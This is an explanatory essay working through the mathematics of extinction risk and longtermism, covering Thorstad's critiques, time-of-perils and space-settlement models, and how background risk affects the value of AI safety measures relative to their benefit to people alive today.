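Stern's 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century, which is higher than Ord's 7.4% for everything except AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that at this rate humanity has a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The reply finds the rate plausible for the next century but considers these longer-run results far too bleak, and attributes them to the assumption that the yearly risk never changes.

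The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's rate at least ten times too high. That makes the risk at most 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, and humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years rises to about 37%. The two rates differ by a factor of ten, and so do the futures they imply. (People who find Stern and Ng equally credible shouldn't simply take the midpoint, because the lower rate dominates the average when the future is long.)

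The same arithmetic converts forecasts of different lengths to risk per century. The 2008 survey covered 92 years, so its 19% is equivalent to 20.5% over a full century. The Metaculus average of 5% covers about 74 years. Subtracting the three percentage points from AI leaves about 2%, or 2.8% per century.

| Rate | Risk per year | Risk per century | Expected centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad's example | 0.22% | 20% | 5 |
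| Stern | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| Ord, without AI | 0.077% | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| Metaculus, without AI | 0.028% | 2.8% | 36 |
| Ng's upper limit | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

Thorstad's 20% reasonably approximates some experts' estimates of total risk this century, but it is much higher than any figure here that excludes AI. Using it for the centuries after a successful AI transition means assuming that AI will stay dangerous or that equally dangerous new technologies will keep arriving. Someone could reasonably believe that, but the surveys don't cover it.

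### Risk over the whole future

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in each century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future. If the period risk is *r*, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The first mistake he identifies is confusing the two, and Bostrom's million-fold figure depends on it.

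The confusion can also make *r* far too high. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of lasting a million years. If they enter 50% as *r*, the expected future is two centuries. But a cumulative risk of 50% over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, corresponds to a risk of only about 0.007% per century. The AI Impacts question sets no end date, so its answers are also cumulative.

A low cumulative risk requires every generation to be careful. In Thorstad's example, the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, but the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. To make up for that, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all.

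The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk when valuing a cut in one particular danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth, assuming ten billion people living for a million years. With one of their three estimates of biological risk, between 0.005% and 0.014% per century, saving a year of life would cost $18 to $50, compared with about $100 by Thorstad's estimate for the best global health charities.

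Thorstad then includes the other extinction risks. If the programme cuts biological risk *b* by a hundredth in every century, it adds about 0.01*b*/*r*² expected centuries. With *r* at 20%, the cost rises 400-fold, to between $7,100 and $20,000. With *r* at 1%, the cost does not change, because 1/*r*² equals 10,000, the number of centuries that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had assumed. It is more realistic to assume that the programme cuts the risk only in the present century. It then adds 0.01*b*/*r* centuries, and the cost rises 2,000-fold with *r* at 20% and 100-fold at 1%. This is the right version for an AI safety measure, which also acts in one century.

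| Published estimate | As published | With *r* at 20% | With *r* at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives on Earth (MacAskill) | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Future lives on Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Future lives in the solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
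| Future lives in the Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10<sup>36</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Cost per life-year, biosecurity (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

At a background extinction risk of 20%, MacAskill's figure falls by a factor of about a million and the Milky Way figure by a factor of 25 billion. The two estimates for Earth start 500 times apart, because MacAskill's is based on 500 million years and the joint estimate on one million. They end up equal because humanity would probably die out within some thousands of years, however long the planet stays habitable.

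*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from December 2025, accepts that such corrections might make safety work about a hundred times less valuable. It argues that the remaining value is enormous as long as there is a modest chance of risk falling close to zero. A commenter answered that the case for safety work then depends on the extra assumption that advanced AI can remove all the other risks, which many funders of such work may not accept.

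### How many people each century holds

The third mistake Thorstad identifies is assuming that the population will fill whatever space it has. Fertility worldwide is about 2.3 births per woman and falling. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections Thorstad uses, find that if fertility settles at 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. That is about three times the number alive now, while MacAskill's estimate is millions of times larger.

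Some demographers hope that groups with large families will become a larger share of the population, and some technologists expect machines to make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not reversed the decline. He accepts that the projections could be wrong. He also thinks digital minds, if people create them, might be much more likely than humans to multiply, so a century after the AI transition could be far more valuable than the current one.

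Population also affects how low *r* must be for safety to come first. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on health care that yields 10,000 healthy years of life for certain with spending it to slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumed that survivors would then settle the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. On his figures, the survival project is better if the risk of extinction is below 0.0135% a year, or 1.34% a century. Thorstad assumed instead that settlers would take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, which slows expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The risk then has to be below 0.145% a century. Ng's upper limit of 1% is below Tarsney's threshold but above Thorstad's. Stern's rate is above both, as are the rates based on Ord and Metaculus, even without the risk from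 AI.

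## Calculate the gap if risk never falls

Suppose humanity gets through the AI transition and then faces the same background risk in every later century. This case is the easiest to calculate. It is also the most favourable to the argument that high background risk narrows the gap, because any later fall in risk would make the future longer.

Thorstad calls this the Simple Model. It assumes that risk is constant and that every century of human life has the same value, *v*.

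### The value of a future at constant risk

Each century adds *v* if humanity survives it, and the chance of surviving the first *t* centuries, counting the present one, is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …

To add up this endless series, multiply both sides by (1 − *r*), which moves every term one place along:

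(1 − *r*)*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …

Subtracting the second line from the first removes everything except the first term. That leaves *rV* = *v*(1 − *r*), and therefore

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth 4*v* when *r* is 20% and 999*v* when *r* is 0.1%. If humanity is certain to survive this century, the future is worth *v*/*r*, which is 5*v* when *r* is 20%.

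### What a cut in this century's risk is worth

Suppose a measure lowers the present century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r* either way, so the measure adds

(1 − *r* + *fr*) × *v*/*r* − (1 − *r*) × *v*/*r* = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* has cancelled out, so halving this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing all of it would be worth only *v*. Thorstad considers a measure that removes one trillionth of the risk, which is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. With *v* at 800 billion life-years, that is about ten months of one person's life. He thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

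The answer changes if the measure cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Call this absolute cut *d*, so that the risk falls from *r* to *r* − *d*. The chance of survival rises by *d*, and the measure is worth

*d* × *v*/*r*

Reducing a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for a 2% risk, so a higher risk makes the measure less valuable here.

The two formulas differ because a relative cut removes more percentage points when the risk is high. A 10% relative cut removes 2 percentage points from a 20% risk but 0.2 from a 2% risk. Each point is worth ten times as much in the safer world, because survivors there have a future ten times as long, so the two effects cancel exactly.

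The right formula depends on how a measure works. If outside testers catch a tenth of dangerous AI systems before release, the measure removes about a tenth of the risk whether that risk is large or small, so the relative formula fits. Shulman and Thornley assume an absolute cut, in which a package of measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand possible worlds. Thorstad raises the absolute version as an objection to his own model, because halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk. The objection further weakens the case of the pessimists he is arguing with, who claim that high risk makes safety work more valuable.

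The exact cancellation also requires this century's risk to equal the risk in each later century. If transition risk is *r*<sub>1</sub> instead, a relative cut is worth *f* × *r*<sub>1</sub> × *v*/*r*. On Ord's figures of a 10% risk from AI and a 7.4% risk from everything else, a measure that removes a tenth of the AI risk is worth about 0.14*v*. If AI risk is 50% and the background risk is still 7.4%, the same measure is worth about 0.68*v*. The value of a relative cut therefore rises with AI risk and falls with the risk in later centuries.

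All of these values are far below Bostrom's. With a constant background risk of 20%, reducing risk by the one-millionth of a percentage point he considered saves 40,000 life-years, or about 550 lives of 73 years each, compared with his estimate of a hundred million lives.

### Dividing by what present people gain

An absolute cut of *d* in transition risk is worth *d* × *v*/*r* to a longtermist. Since the present stake is about 0.4*v*, it is worth *d* × 0.4*v* to people alive today. The size of the cut disappears from the ratio:

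gap = (*v*/*r*) ÷ 0.4*v* = 2.5/*r*

So the gap depends only on background risk, not on how large the measure is or whether the cut is relative or absolute. The figures below are calculated here from Thorstad's formula and the 0.4*v* stake, and are not published estimates. Each row values a one-point cut in transition risk.

| Background risk per century | Longtermist value | Present-person value | Gap |
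|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05*v* | 0.004*v* | 12.5 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.06*v* | 0.004*v* | 15 |
| 2% | 0.5*v* | 0.004*v* | 125 |
| 0.2% | 5*v* | 0.004*v* | 1,250 |
| 0.02% | 50*v* | 0.004*v* | 12,500 |

The one-point cut is worth 3.2 billion life-years to present people in every row. To a longtermist, it is worth 40 billion life-years at a 20% background risk and 40 trillion at 0.02%.

A 12.5-fold gap is tiny compared with the million-fold gap that follows from Bostrom's billion-year future, but it is still large by the standards of ordinary policy. Even with a one-in-five chance of extinction in every century to come, a government that counted only a safety measure's benefits to living citizens would ignore more than nine-tenths of the value a longtermist assigns to it.

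If the catastrophe comes ten years from now, the gap is a little wider, because the present stake has fallen to about 0.3*v* while the longtermist has lost only a tenth of a century. With *r* at 20%, the gap is 4.9*v* ÷ 0.3*v*, or about 16.

### Why the gap narrows without closing

The Simple Model treats a century as either wholly lived or wholly lost, but people alive today will die partway through it. Counting in years gives a more accurate formula and shows why the gap stays above 1.

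Let *h* be the hazard, the constant yearly rate of extinction. A background risk of 20% a century means a hazard of about 0.22% a year. If the population stays at its present size, the longtermist expects it to last 1/*h* years on average, or about 450 years at this rate.

Now suppose that everyone alive today has *L* years left if no catastrophe comes. The chance of getting through *t* years without one is e<sup>−*ht*</sup>. Adding up this chance for every year until *L* gives the number of years a person can expect to live:

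(1 − e<sup>−*hL*</sup>)/*h*

Dividing the longtermist's 1/*h* by this gives

gap = 1/(1 − e<sup>−*hL*</sup>)

The denominator is the chance that the catastrophe comes within *L* years, while people alive today would still be living. The gap is therefore the inverse of that chance. If the chance is one in twelve, the gap is 12.

| Background risk per century | Gap if people have 40 years left | Gap if people have 1,000 years left |
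|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 6 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 124 | 5.5 |
| 0.2% | 1,250 | 50 |
| 0.02% | 12,500 | 500 |

With ordinary lifespans, the yearly formula gives nearly the same gap between the two valuations as the simpler 2.5/*r*. The gap falls below 10 only if background risk is above 23% a century. It falls to 2 at about 82% a century, which means an even chance of extinction within 40 years and is far above any estimate of background risk.

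Longer lives narrow the gap much more effectively. If AI could extend lives to a thousand years, as Bostrom supposes, and extinction risk were 20% a century, people alive today would probably live until humanity went extinct. They would then have nearly as much to lose as humanity does on the longtermist view. At 2% a century, they would probably live out their thousand years without a catastrophe, and the gap would be a factor of 5.5.

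The figure of 1.1 assumes that everyone dies at the same age. Bostrom's long-lived people instead face a small, constant yearly risk of dying from accident or illness. If that risk is *m*, the gap is 1 + *m*/*h*. With an average of a thousand years left, *m* is 0.1%, and the gap at an extinction risk of 20% a century is about 1.4. Both figures assume a constant population, which would mean very few births once people stopped dying of old age. If people kept having children at close to today's rate, the population would grow and the gap would widen again.

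### If later centuries are worth more

The Simple Model also leaves out any growth in the value of a century. *High risk, low reward* tests several patterns of it. Under linear growth the tenth century is worth 10*v*, under quadratic growth 100*v*, and under cubic growth 1,000*v*. (The present century counts as the first and is worth *v* in every pattern.)

For linear growth, surviving the present century is worth

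*v* × [1 + 2(1 − *r*) + 3(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + …] = *v*/*r*<sup>2</sup>

The series in brackets is the square of 1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + …, which adds up to 1/*r*, so the series in brackets adds up to 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>. The other patterns give longer formulas. In the table below, the value per unit of probability is the value of turning certain extinction this century into certain survival, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of it. The last column divides by the present stake of 0.4*v*, which is again new arithmetic.

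| Growth in the value of a century | Value per unit of probability | At *r* = 20% | Gap at *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *v*/*r* | 5*v* | 12.5 |
| Linear | *v*/*r*<sup>2</sup> | 25*v* | 62.5 |
| Quadratic | *v*(2 − *r*)/*r*<sup>3</sup> | 225*v* | 563 |
| Cubic | *v*(*r*<sup>2</sup> − 6*r* + 6)/*r*<sup>4</sup> | 3,025*v* | 7,563 |

Fast growth therefore widens the gap again, even if the risk stays high. The gap is six times as wide for someone who expects cubic growth and a 20% background risk as for someone who expects no growth and a 0.2% risk.

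Under cubic growth, though, nearly four-fifths of the 3,025*v* at a 20% risk comes from after the tenth century, and humanity has only an 11% chance of getting that far even if it survives this century. A longtermist who accepts this figure is mostly valuing an unlikely but very large future.

Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk for each pattern, assuming risk is the same in every century.

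| Growth | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

He draws two lessons from the linear and quadratic rows. First, growth makes safety work more valuable at every level of risk, but not astronomically valuable for a pessimist. Even with quadratic growth, the measure is worth less than five present centuries at a 20% risk. Second, high risk reduces the measure's value by a larger factor when growth is faster. Raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides that value by 100 under linear growth, about 11,000 under quadratic growth and more than a million under cubic growth.

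But Thorstad compares these values with the value of the present century to ask whether they are astronomical. They are very large compared with what present people gain. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth removes two percentage points, which is worth 0.008*v* to people alive today. The 4.5*v* that he finds modest is more than 500 times that.

### Reasons to doubt such growth

In the appendix to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad warns against assuming cubic growth. The usual argument is that settlers will spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, so the volume they occupy will grow with the cube of time. He replies that a civilisation would have to be very intent on expansion to keep this up for many centuries. Even people able to travel between stars might not want to settle every planet they could reach.

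Expansion also has to begin soon to add much value. At a 20% risk, if the value of a century stays at *v* for ten centuries and then grows cubically from that level, the value per unit of probability falls from 3,025*v* to about 330*v*. After a delay of fifty centuries it is 5*v*, the same as with no growth at all, because humanity almost certainly dies out before growth starts.

Thorstad's other reason is that forecasts show the population declining. Geruso and Spears project only twenty to thirty billion more births. At 73 years each, those people would live between 1.5 and 2.2 trillion life-years. Adding the 320 billion life-years of people alive today and dividing by that 320 billion gives a gap of about 6 to 8, which is below 12.5 even with no extinction risk. Even the Simple Model's constant *v* would then be too optimistic, and falling birth rates would narrow the gap more than background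 risk does.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden use standard population models to argue that other kinds of spending can also bring long-lasting social benefits, and that some of this spending is at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

These forecasts extend today's fertility patterns, which AI could change. Population growth would not have to continue forever to matter. If the population rose tenfold after the AI transition and then stayed at that level, the gap at a 20% background risk would be about 100.

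Exponential growth, in which value rises by the same percentage every century, would have a larger effect. If growth is fast enough to offset the risk, the expected value of the future is infinite. At a 20% risk, this takes growth of 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year. (The appendix describes its growth rates as annual, but its formula applies them once per century.) Slower growth has a small effect, with growth of 10% a century raising the value of a 10% cut in risk from 0.1*v* to about 0.2*v*.

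Thorstad thinks endless exponential growth is implausible. Economies have grown this way for only a few centuries of human history. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries. Wealth is also a poor measure of the value of a life, since being a million times richer does not make someone a million times happier. These are strong objections to endless growth, but growth needs to last only a few dozen centuries to matter, because beyond that a 20% risk per century leaves little chance that anyone is still alive.

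### Tarsney's model of space settlement

The patterns above are convenient algebra. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, starts from physical assumptions about how fast people could settle other stars. His cubic growth model values a small increase, *p*, in the chance that humanity is still alive in the year 3022, a thousand years after he was writing. It counts only benefits from that year on:

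value = *p* × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by year *t*) × e<sup>−*ht*</sup> d*t*

The integral adds up the value of every future year, giving less weight to years humanity is less likely to reach. Tarsney assumes that Earth keeps producing six billion healthy life-years a year, that each settled star supports 300 million people on average, and that settlement begins in 3022 and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time until people have filled the Milky Way, then more slowly, because stars are much sparser outside it.

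Tarsney's hazard adds the chance of catastrophe to the chance that another intelligent species would replace humanity if it died out. Such a species might eventually evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, and from then on it would no longer matter that humanity had once been saved. He thinks the chance of replacement is at most one in a million a year, so it makes a difference only when the risk of catastrophe is already very low.

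Tarsney then estimates *p*, the amount by which a million dollars could raise humanity's chance of reaching 3022. He reasons that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could surely raise that chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two-trillionths of that labour, so *p* is at least 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He considers this figure far too low and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism. A value of 1 in the table means that the million dollars does exactly as much good as it would in the health programme he compares it with.

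| Yearly hazard | Risk per century | Value if people settle the stars | Value if people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 47 million | 0.012 |

The last column comes from Tarsney's steady state model, in which the population stays on Earth at a constant size, as in the Simple Model. In that model, a hazard ten times lower makes survival worth ten times more. In the settlement model, the same reduction can make survival worth ten thousand times more, because people have more time both to reach new stars and to live around them. If humanity stays on Earth, spending on survival beats the health programme only when the hazard is below about one in eighty million a year.

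### What settlement does to the gap

Tarsney compares two ways of spending money, so his results depend on the small number *p*. The gap is between two valuations of the same measure, so *p* drops out. The calculation below is not his, but it uses his assumptions about space. It takes a population of eight billion on Earth and adds the settlements he describes, allowing for the chance that humanity dies out before 3022.

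| Background risk per century | Gap if people stay on Earth | Gap if people settle the stars from 3022 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 14 |
| 7.4% (Ord, without AI) | 33 | about 730 |
| 2% | 124 | about 250,000 |

At a 20% risk of extinction per century, space settlement hardly changes the gap, because humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years, and those who do reach the stars can expect only a few more centuries. At 7.4%, which many people would still call alarming, settlement widens the gap more than twentyfold.

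The result for 20% is uncertain because it depends on how densely stars are packed near Earth and how fast settlers spread. Tarsney assumes the Milky Way's stars are spread evenly over a vast sphere, which he notes undercounts the nearby stars that settlers would reach first. If nearby stars were a hundred times as dense as his average, the gap at 20% would be about 250. He thinks the model partly makes up for this by giving every new settlement its full population at once. If settlers spread at a two-hundredth of the speed of light, as Thorstad suggests, they reach 8,000 times fewer stars in the same time. Settlement then adds almost nothing at 20%, even with the denser stars.

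The assumption about what lives around the stars matters more than any of these. Tarsney also describes a scenario, based on an estimate by Bostrom, in which people surround each star with computers and use its energy to run simulated minds. Each star then supports the equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> happy human lives at a time. The gap at 20% is then close to 10<sup>17</sup>, and no plausible background risk brings it back down. So the argument that high risk narrows the gap works only if we doubt that anything like this will happen, or give it so little weight that it has almost no effect on the average.

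A measure can have a wide gap and still not be worth paying for. Tarsney's survival project and his health programme are equally good at a hazard of 0.0135% a year, and the gap there is over a million. The survival project only just breaks even because he assumes that a million dollars buys very little extra safety.

### Measures that lower risk in every century

A safety measure could also go on working. An institution founded to control dangerous technology might last for several centuries, and later generations might keep using a good method for checking AI systems. Suppose a measure lowers the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, starting with this one. Putting (1 − *f*)*r* in place of *r* in the Simple Model and subtracting the original value gives

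*v* × [1 − (1 − *f*)*r*]/[(1 − *f*)*r*] − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = (*v*/*r*) × *f*/(1 − *f*)

With *r* at 20%, cutting risk by 10% in every century is worth 5*v* × 1/9, or five-ninths of *v*. That is about five and a half times the 0.1*v* gained from the same cut in the present century alone. Thorstad considers five-ninths of a century's value modest for a measure that has to work for as long as humanity exists. A 90% cut in every century is worth 45*v*.

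A permanent cut does widen the gap when its value is compared with what present people gain. They benefit only from the two-percentage-point reduction in this century's risk, worth 0.008*v*, so the gap is about 70 instead of 12.5. At a 2% risk, it is about 7,000.

At a risk of 20% a century, most of the benefit of a 10% cut comes early, because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to receive the rest. A cut that lasts three centuries is worth about 0.25*v*, and one that lasts ten is worth about 0.48*v*, which is 86% of the value of a permanent cut. An institution therefore needs to last only a thousand years to achieve most of what is possible. At lower risks, it would need to last much longer. Muñoz Morán extended the model to let the duration of a risk cut vary.

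An AI safety measure's lasting effect on background risk could easily matter more than its direct effect on AI risk. Suppose transition risk is 10% and background risk is 20%. Cutting transition risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05*v*. If the same measure also permanently lowered background risk from 20% to 18%, it would be worth about 0.56*v*, eleven times as much. Anyone claiming such an effect would have to explain how the measure reduces dangers as different as pandemics and nuclear war, and why later generations would not have found the same protection themselves.

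The formula has no upper limit, because *f*/(1 − *f*) grows without bound as *f* approaches 1. Removing all risk from the present century is worth *v*, and removing it from the next ten centuries is worth 10*v*. A measure that removed all risk from every century would have infinite value, whatever the starting risk. Thorstad knows of no proposed measure that could do this.

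## Calculate the gap if risk falls after the AI transition

If every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, a safety measure is worth about 12.5 times as much to a longtermist as to people alive today. But many people who think this century is very dangerous expect later ones to be much safer. If risk falls within a few centuries, the expected future is far longer.

### The time-of-perils model

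Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* models a dangerous period of *N* centuries, including the present one, each with the same high risk *r*. If humanity survives them all, the risk falls permanently to a post-peril risk, *r*<sub>low</sub>. As in the Simple Model, every century is worth *v* and nothing of value follows a catastrophe.

Once the danger has passed, the future is worth

*V*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*(1 − *r*<sub>low</sub>)/*r*<sub>low</sub>

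which is the Simple Model's formula with the lower risk in it. A post-peril risk of 0.1% makes *V*<sub>safe</sub> 999*v*. Humanity's chance of getting that far is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Thorstad shows that today's world is worth an average of *V*<sub>safe</sub> and the value of a world stuck at the high risk, weighted by that chance. With two dangerous centuries at 20%, the average is 0.64 × 999*v* + 0.36 × 4*v*, or about 641*v*. It would be 4*v* if the risk never fell.

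Now suppose a measure lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* times the value of surviving. Survivors have this century, worth *v*, a chance of 1 − *r* of living through the next, and so on to the end of the dangerous period. After this century *N* − 1 dangerous centuries remain, so their chance of reaching safety is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Surviving is therefore worth

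*v*[1 + (1 − *r*) + … + (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>] + (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*V*<sub>safe</sub>

The series in brackets adds up to [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>]/*r*. Multiplying everything by *fr* gives Thorstad's result:

value of the measure = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*V*<sub>safe</sub>

The term before the plus sign is the value the measure adds during the dangerous centuries. It can never exceed *fv*, the value of the same cut if risk stays high forever. The term after the plus sign is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and Thorstad calls it the crucial factor. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, with two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the dangerous centuries contribute 0.036*v* and the safe ones 15.98*v*, so nearly all of the value comes from the safe centuries.

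### How short and how safe

Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% relative cut in risk for dangerous periods of different lengths, with risk at 20% per century during each period. The last row shows the gap, which is each value in his 0.1% row divided by 0.008*v*. That is what the cut is worth to people alive today, since it removes two percentage points of risk.

| Post-peril risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
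|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Gap at 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 350 | 48 | 12.5 |

The measure has a very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Each extra century at 20% risk cuts the chance of reaching safety by a fifth. Ten extra centuries cut that chance about ninefold, so the post-peril risk would have to be about nine times lower to compensate. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, a lower post-peril risk makes almost no difference, because even if humanity survives the present century, it has only about one chance in 56,000 of reaching the end of the danger. The gap is then back at 12.5, the same as if risk never fell.

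In Thorstad's example, someone with a 20% chance of dying each day has a 64% chance of surviving a weekend but only about a one in 10<sup>35</sup> chance of surviving a year.

He also thinks that if post-peril risk is even 1%, it is very hard to make safety work astronomically valuable in any version of the model. But with two dangerous centuries and 1% risk afterward, the gap is still about 200, even though the measure is worth less than two present centuries.

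Higher risk during the dangerous centuries still narrows the gap, as long as there is more than one of them. With ten dangerous centuries at 20% risk each, followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, the gap is about 350. It is about 1,000 if the risk in each dangerous century is 10%, and about 1,600 if it is 5%.

### If the danger lasts one century

The simplest version of the AI case has *N* = 1. Humanity faces the AI transition this century, and survivors go straight to the post-peril risk. The two parts of Thorstad's formula then combine into

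value of the measure = *fr* × *v*/*r*<sub>low</sub>

so each unit of probability is worth *v*/*r*<sub>low</sub>. Dividing by the present stake of 0.4*v* gives a gap of 2.5/*r*<sub>low</sub>, which is 250 at a post-peril risk of 1%, 2,500 at 0.1% and 25,000 at 0.01%.

This is the constant-risk formula with the post-peril risk in place of the background risk. As before, the size of the AI risk does not affect the gap.

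Without growth in population or welfare, the gap has an upper limit because Earth will not stay habitable forever. If it stays habitable for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the limit is about 25 million. The gap would come close to that limit only if the post-peril extinction risk were well below one in ten million per century.

The case *N* = 1 assumes that every danger ends with the AI transition. Suppose instead that only the AI risk ends then, and the 7.4% risk per century that Ord's figures imply for everything else continues before falling to 0.1%. The gap is about 2,150 if those other dangers last two more centuries, 1,200 if they last ten, 86 if they last fifty and 33 if they never end. A thousand more years of the other dangers would only halve the gap, because humanity would still have a 46% chance of surviving them.

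Longer lives would change these figures much more. A superintelligence that can protect humanity from pandemics and war may also be able to cure ageing, as Bostrom supposes. If people alive today could expect another 1,400 years and the population stayed constant, the gap at a post-peril risk of 0.1% would be about 70 instead of 2,500. That is still far above the 1.3 that a constant 20% risk gives with the same lifespans.

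### Step risks and state risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes the two kinds of risk in these calculations. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates for as long as it lasts. For example, a soldier with his head above the parapet is in more danger the longer he stays there. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation and disappears once the move is complete. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

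A step risk, which humanity faces only once, doesn't shorten the future of those who survive it. If the transition carries a 50% extinction risk and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, survivors can expect about 1,000 centuries. If the 50% were instead a state risk that returned every century, they could expect two. A safety measure changes the outcome only in worlds where humanity survives because of it, so its longtermist value depends on how long the future is in those worlds.

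The forum entry also infers that most existential risk comes from steps, because most of it comes from human activity rather than nature. This inference is weak because human activity also creates state risks. Bostrom himself counts nuclear war as one, since the danger builds up for as long as rival countries with no authority above them hold nuclear weapons. Engineered pandemics may be similar, because knowledge of how to make a pathogen persists. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for more than half of this century's risk, but much of the 7.4% risk from other sources could be state risk, which would continue until something reduced it.

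How much that matters depends on the size of the state risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom thinks the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of AI. If so, the gap could be wide even if AI did nothing to make the world safer, because survivors would face the same low risks as before. With Ng's upper limit of 1% per century, the gap would be 250.

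A long series of step risks has the same effect as a state risk. If every century brought a new technology with a one-off 10% chance of ending humanity, the odds would be the same as under a constant background risk of 10%, and the gap would be 25. If only five such technologies came after AI, one in each of the next five centuries, and the risk then fell to 0.1%, the gap would be about 1,500.

### Muñoz Morán's model

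Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023) summarises a model that Muñoz Morán built for the research organisation to handle more complicated futures. The model works in years instead of centuries, and users can enter any path for risk and value. It multiplies each year's value by the chance that humanity is still alive, then adds up the results.

In one worked example, extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. A measure that halves the risk for the first five years raises the expected length of humanity's future from 5,116.5 to 5,145.2 years, a gain worth about 28.6 years of a world like ours. The measure also lowers the chance of extinction in those five years by about 0.55 percentage points. For people alive today, with 40 years left to live, that is worth 0.55% of 40 years, or 0.22 years. The longtermist value is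 therefore about 130 times the present-person value.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the universe ends after 10,000 years. At a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would have a good chance of surviving that long. Without the time limit, the measure would be worth about 45 years and the gap would be a little over 200.

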